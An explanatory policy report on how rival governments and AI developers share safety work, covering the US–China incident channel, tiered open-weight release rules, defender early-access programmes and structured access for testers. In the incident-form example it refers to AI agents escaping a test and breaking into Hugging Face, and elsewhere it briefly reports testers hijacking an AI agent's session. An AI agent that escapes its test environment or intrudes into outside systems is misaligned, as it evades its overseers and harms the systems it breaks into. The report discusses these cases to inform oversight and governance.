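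The International AI Safety Report is the broadest of these efforts. Its experts review the published evidence to give governments a shared account of it. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that open models have large benefits for research and business, particularly for people with few resources, but that a release cannot be undone, safeguards are weaker and use is unmonitored. They do not recommend a policy, which is probably one reason why experts nominated by governments as different as Britain's and China's could advise on the same document. The United States backed the previous edition but declined to back this one, *Time* reported.

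A report of this kind reveals no secrets, because it uses evidence that is already public. It is also slow to reflect new developments. The 2026 edition came out in February, before the jumps in AI hacking ability that spring.

National AI safety institutes exchange more current knowledge by testing models together. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, which required OpenAI to give them early access. That November, a network of institutes from ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, ran a trial exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. Bucknall and colleagues note that the network used testing software that two members, Britain and Singapore, had already built. The institutes found that small differences in method, or in how each had compressed the model to run it, could change the results. Two governments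 unaware of this could suspect each other of dishonesty if they got different scores for the same model.

The network, which does not include China, also used open models from Mistral and Google in later exercises covering ten languages. Open weights suit this work because every institute can run the same file without asking a company's permission. Sharing weights therefore makes it easier to share findings, a benefit usually missing from arguments about misuse.

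American and Chinese researchers cooperate more than their governments do. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers and still held that place when they wrote, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign author.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI in November 2023 and first met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The clearest result was a statement by the two presidents in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

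On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The proposal did not include export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Leaving them out was sensible, since the two sides were unlikely to settle that dispute and it could have blocked everything else.

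The presidents' summit a few days later ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. Each government instead published its own statement, both of which are quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the two terms probably mean the same thing. But neither statement defines an incident, and an American official who took "super intelligence" literally might report far less than a Chinese official expected.

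By 10 November, Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The countries were still developing the alert channel two days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

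In mid-November the channel had still only been promised, and there is no public record of anyone using it since. Even once it is finished, governments could use it to share only what they know. Companies usually learn of incidents first, and if a government hears about one late, its warning to others will also be late.

### Which safety work rivals can share

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

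Bucknall and colleagues ask which AI safety work has a similar character. They check each area for four risks:

1. The work might make AI more capable everywhere. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it safer and also more useful.
2. It might help the rival catch up.
3. It might expose other secrets. Two countries that study how AI could attack a power grid would have to discuss the weak points of real ones.
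4. It might give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software they build together.

They apply these checks to verification methods, common protocols, shared infrastructure and model evaluation, and judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on the first two.

Verification means confirming an existing claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. If the method is well designed, the inspector learns very little beyond whether the claim is true. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified cameras of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still notice how its security works, and a country that helped design the method could leave itself a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people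 who find flaws in them.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. They score well because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The remaining danger is political, since countries and companies sometimes steer international standards to favour their own products.

Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. A computing cluster for safety research can also train a model used to design weapons. Evaluation is harder to classify because the risk depends on the test. Testing a model for false or biased answers reveals little sensitive information, but a good test of hacking ability requires sensitive knowledge of hacking. The best ways of drawing out a model's full ability also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and some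 developers have since built it into their products.

### An incident report put through the four checks

The protocols Bucknall and colleagues discuss include a common form for reporting incidents. Suppose the United States and China had one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. A short version might give the date, the kind of system, what it did, whom it affected, whether it was still active, and a person to call.

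The first check raises no problem, because knowing that agents escaped doesn't make anyone's model more capable. The second check depends on how much detail the form asks for. The agents' full reasoning would explain the incident best, but Chinese developers could also train on it, so an American official should leave it out.

The third check is for secrets that aren't about AI. Hugging Face is a private website, so naming it does little harm. If the agents had broken into a military network or an electricity company, a rival could learn from the same line on the form where the defences had failed. The form therefore needs an option to describe the victim only by type until someone has fixed the flaw.

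The fourth check is to consider what a dishonest partner could do. It could send a false alarm to make the other side shut down a useful system, or hide a real warning among trivial ones. A rule on how serious an incident must be to be reported, and a way to ask follow-up questions, would reduce both problems. Neither would help if a government reported nothing.

Even after these checks, China's officials would learn from the form that agents of a certain kind had escaped and spread, that the cause was not a foreign attack, and whom to ask. They could warn their own companies the same day. They could not learn how the escape worked, which those companies would most want to know, until OpenAI had repaired the flaw.

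Bucknall and colleagues assess only the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits for later work, so their ranking does not show which kinds of cooperation are most worthwhile. Protocols are low-risk partly because they transfer so little knowledge. The ranking is also based on reasoning about each kind of work, with a few historical examples, rather than on a record of how AI projects between rivals turned out. It does not cover the problem Stafford and colleagues raised, that a shared safety discovery can make both sides more willing to use a more dangerous system.

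It does offer a way to judge the exchange on testing that Bessent described. "Best practices" could mean procedures, such as how long before a release testing should start and who should see the results. Comparing these amounts to writing a protocol and carries little risk. The term could also cover the hacking tests themselves, or methods for getting the most out of a model, and Bucknall and colleagues expect more difficulty with exchanging those.

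## Arrangements between open and closed access

Governments have not agreed on how dangerous a model must be before its developer should keep the weights private, so some developers have started writing their own rules. Some use test results to decide whether to release the weights, some give a strong model only to people they have vetted, and some let outsiders examine a model that stays on the company's computers.

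### DeepSeek's three levels

Under tiered release, a developer decides how openly to release a model based on its measured risk. In a policy summary posted on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek applies this idea to four domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation such as mass deception, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. In each domain, according to 新京报's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

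DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading closed models available through an API, and uses the results to assign the model a level in each domain.

| Level | Ability in the domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
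| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a safety margin |

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how close the model's remaining risk comes to a level it treats as unacceptable. The company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish the full analysis, as ChinaTechNews notes. If the risk is too high, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

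Press accounts differ on which models must be tested without filters. 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) lists these tests as a condition for L2, while 刘 reports that they are required for every model meant for open release. The broader rule makes more sense, since downloaded copies don't include the filters. But turning off the filters seems to leave the model's trained refusals in place, which would make this a weaker test than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

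The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it sees a need. DeepSeek also separates the teams that test models from those that manage releases. These are reasonable precautions, but the people deciding still work for a company with a stake in the outcome. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

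### An invented model

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that is good at hacking and mediocre in the other three domains. With the filters off, it gets these scores on an invented scale from 0 to 100:

| Domain | New model | Best open model | Best closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 62 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 41 | 55 | 72 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 48 | 57 | 66 | L1 |
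| Loss of control | 35 | 44 | 58 | L1 |

The new model averages 48.5, while the best open scores average 54.5. A rule based on overall ability would therefore let DeepSeek publish the model under standard procedures. But DeepSeek grades each domain separately, so the hacking score alone triggers the L2 conditions.

The committee could approve a staged release that gives security teams the model a few weeks before everyone else. It could ask DeepSeek to remove some of the model's hacking ability, but that would be difficult because attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge. It could also keep the weights private and let DeepSeek sell access through its API, since hosted and open releases need separate approvals. A hospital abroad that cannot send patient records to DeepSeek's servers would then have to keep using an older model.

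The model would reach L3 with a hacking score of 80 or more. None of the open models in the 2026 hacking tests had caught up with the best closed model, so none would have reached L3 in that domain. The strictest level will rarely affect open-weight developers unless their models catch up with the frontier.

### How each release raises the baseline

If a rival with no such policy publishes a model that scores 72 at hacking, DeepSeek's model, still at 70, drops from L2 to L1. DeepSeek can then publish it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

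For a single release this is sensible, because withholding a model protects hardly anyone if attackers can already download a better one. The method's main weakness is that, over several releases, an ability can go from nearly forbidden to routine without anyone deciding that it has become safe. A hacking score of 85 would count as L3 today. If the best closed model reaches 95 next year, 85 will be only L2, and once somebody publishes a model at that level, anything slightly weaker will be L1.

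The same weakness affects the EU's code of practice, which drops the duty to secure a model's weights once a more capable model is available for download. DeepSeek partly anticipates the problem. 智东西 reports that the company's risk estimates must record both the risk a release adds by itself and what it adds to the risk from earlier releases. But a model at L1 does not need a red-line analysis, so a large cumulative risk may not stop its release.

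Fixing the comparison date, which is also the remedy for marginal risk, would keep the total increase visible. If the date were today, the rival's model would count as 10 points above the baseline, and a later model scoring 80 would count as 18 above it. Someone would still have to decide how many points above the baseline to allow.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a proposal from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the burden of proof on the developer. It would allow developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. Under DeepSeek's rule, by contrast, a model can qualify for L1 simply because a stronger one is already public.

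The proposal also gives roles to outside evaluators, standard-setters and governments, because companies' own standards vary so much. One company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open models of early 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. A shared standard would help, but only if most leading developers followed it. If careful developers held back while a careless one published, they would lose customers and prevent little harm.

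### Thresholds that do not depend on rivals

The usual reply to the baseline problem is an absolute threshold, a level of danger above which no developer publishes the weights, whatever its rivals have done. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) partly provides one. Concordia AI and Z.ai co-wrote it and published it in November. The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green model. For a yellow one, they should consider a staged release, access for vetted users or a hosted service. They should suspend the release of a red one.

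The framework is stricter about testing than DeepSeek's policy. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary for developers to measure, before any open release, what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a model by retraining it. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because nobody can monitor it or cut off its users. But they leave out loss of control, which DeepSeek includes, because they say there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse.

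The framework's threshold depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can withstand the harm. Better defences move this threshold, but a rival's release does not automatically do so. If hospitals learned to patch their software in days, a model that had been too dangerous to publish might become acceptable. This principle is sensible but hard to apply. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement over separate tests for each factor, so two honest committees could disagree about the same model.

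Even when a threshold is precise, it can be hard to tell whether a model crosses it. Suppose developers agreed not to publish any model that doubles the share of novices who can complete the core tasks of a virology technique. In the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, about 5 per cent of the novices with a model succeeded. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 870 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, but the trial had 153. Written tests are faster and cheaper, but they probably overstate what novices could do in a laboratory. A developer that wanted to be safe would have to set the threshold low and hold back some harmless models.

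Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access, including through the API, and finally it published the weights. This gave defenders some warning but did not make the model harmless, since GLM-5.3 could build attacks from Firefox fixes.

### Early access for defenders

A company can also keep its weights private and let selected defenders use the model before anyone else. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too good at hacking for general release. AISI found that the model completed all 32 steps of a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done.

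Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and named eleven launch partners, all based in the United States. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and offered participants up to $100 million in credits to use the model.

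Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in its Firefox browser. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22.

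Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. When Anthropic announced the programme, more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Volunteers maintain many widely used programs, and they have to check each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups, much less than the value of the credits for finding more flaws.

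OpenAI admits more people through Trusted Access for Cyber, which it started in February 2026. Individuals prove their identity, and companies apply for their teams. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests, and said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also said its security tool had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious flaws, but that figure covers the tool's work in general, so it does not measure what the vetted users achieved. OpenAI did not break down users by country in its announcement.

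Outsiders can benefit from these programmes without being admitted. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the update protects a clinic in Kenya as well as a bank in New York. But a health ministry that runs its own records system doesn't get this protection, because nobody with access to the model is examining that system. The programmes therefore most clearly leave out people who depend on local or specialised software, especially in countries where the company has few partners.

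The developer decides who gets access, but its government can overrule it. When the US Commerce Department began to relax its June order on Anthropic's models, it restored access to a group of American organisations first. A foreign defender therefore needs approval from both the developer and the developer's government, and either can withdraw it suddenly.

Vetting can also fail. In April Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorised people had been using Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. This is less serious than a leak of the weights, because Anthropic could still cut off those users.

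The defenders' head start ends when another developer publishes an equally capable model. If open models follow four to seven months behind, as AISI measured for hacking, defenders who got Mythos Preview in April had until between August and November. They may have had longer, because that estimate does not cover jumps in capability as large as this one. Such a programme helps most if its members spend those months getting fixes to users.

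### Testing a model without holding it

Toby Shevlane, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on attackers and defenders, coined the term "structured access" in 2022. When a lab publishes a model, people can use, change and copy it. A lab that keeps the model on its own machines can let people use it without letting them change or copy it.

Under an arrangement between open and closed access, a lab might let researchers turn off the usual filters, see the model's hidden reasoning or retrain a copy that they cannot download. The lab can also offer different terms to different people, which is impossible once the weights are public.

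Outside testers have found flaws this way without needing their own copy of the weights. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a known way of tricking AI agents, the weaknesses let an attacker take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about its safeguards against biological misuse, helped by special access that included having some of the safeguards turned off.

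Tse and colleagues argue that testers need full access to an open model's weights and internal workings to judge how well it would resist tampering. A developer that plans to publish a model should therefore give its testers more than an ordinary API.

Testers may also want to keep their questions secret from the developer. A good test of dangerous biological knowledge can itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that sees the questions could train its model on them. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and could see most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but outsiders could not check whether it kept to the agreement. Epoch AI prepared a separate set of problems that OpenAI could not see. Even when testers withhold questions beforehand, testing a hosted model usually means sending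 them through the developer's servers.

In a 2024 pilot, Anthropic, AISI and the non-profit OpenMined tried to protect the secrets of both the developer and the tester. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. This resembles the secure environments for medical data, except that both sides have secrets to protect.

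1. The enclave produces a signed description of the program it is running, and both sides check it.
2. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the tester sends the encrypted questions.
3. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test.
4. Only the results that both sides agreed to share leave the enclave.

The partners used GPT-2, whose weights had been public for five years, and a public set of biology questions in place of real secrets. The pilot showed that the steps work together, but not that they would work for a frontier model, which is far larger and has to run on many chips at once.

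Enclaves also have security flaws. In October 2025 researchers extracted secrets from several kinds of enclave with less than $1,000 of equipment, though they needed physical access to the computer. If the test runs in the developer's data centre, the developer has that access, so the tester still has to trust the developer. A neutral data centre would be better for the tester, but the developer would then have to send its weights outside the company.

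In all these arrangements, the developer usually chooses the testers and decides how long they have and how much they can see. American and British government institutes have had the best access. Most countries have no institute that a leading developer would be likely to invite. China has several government institutes, but an American company has strong reasons not to let them test an unreleased model.

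Researchers without access to a closed model benefit if another developer publishes an equally capable one, because they can study the published model in full. But they still need permission from the closed model's developer to test whether that product's filters work or whether its agents escape from their test environments.
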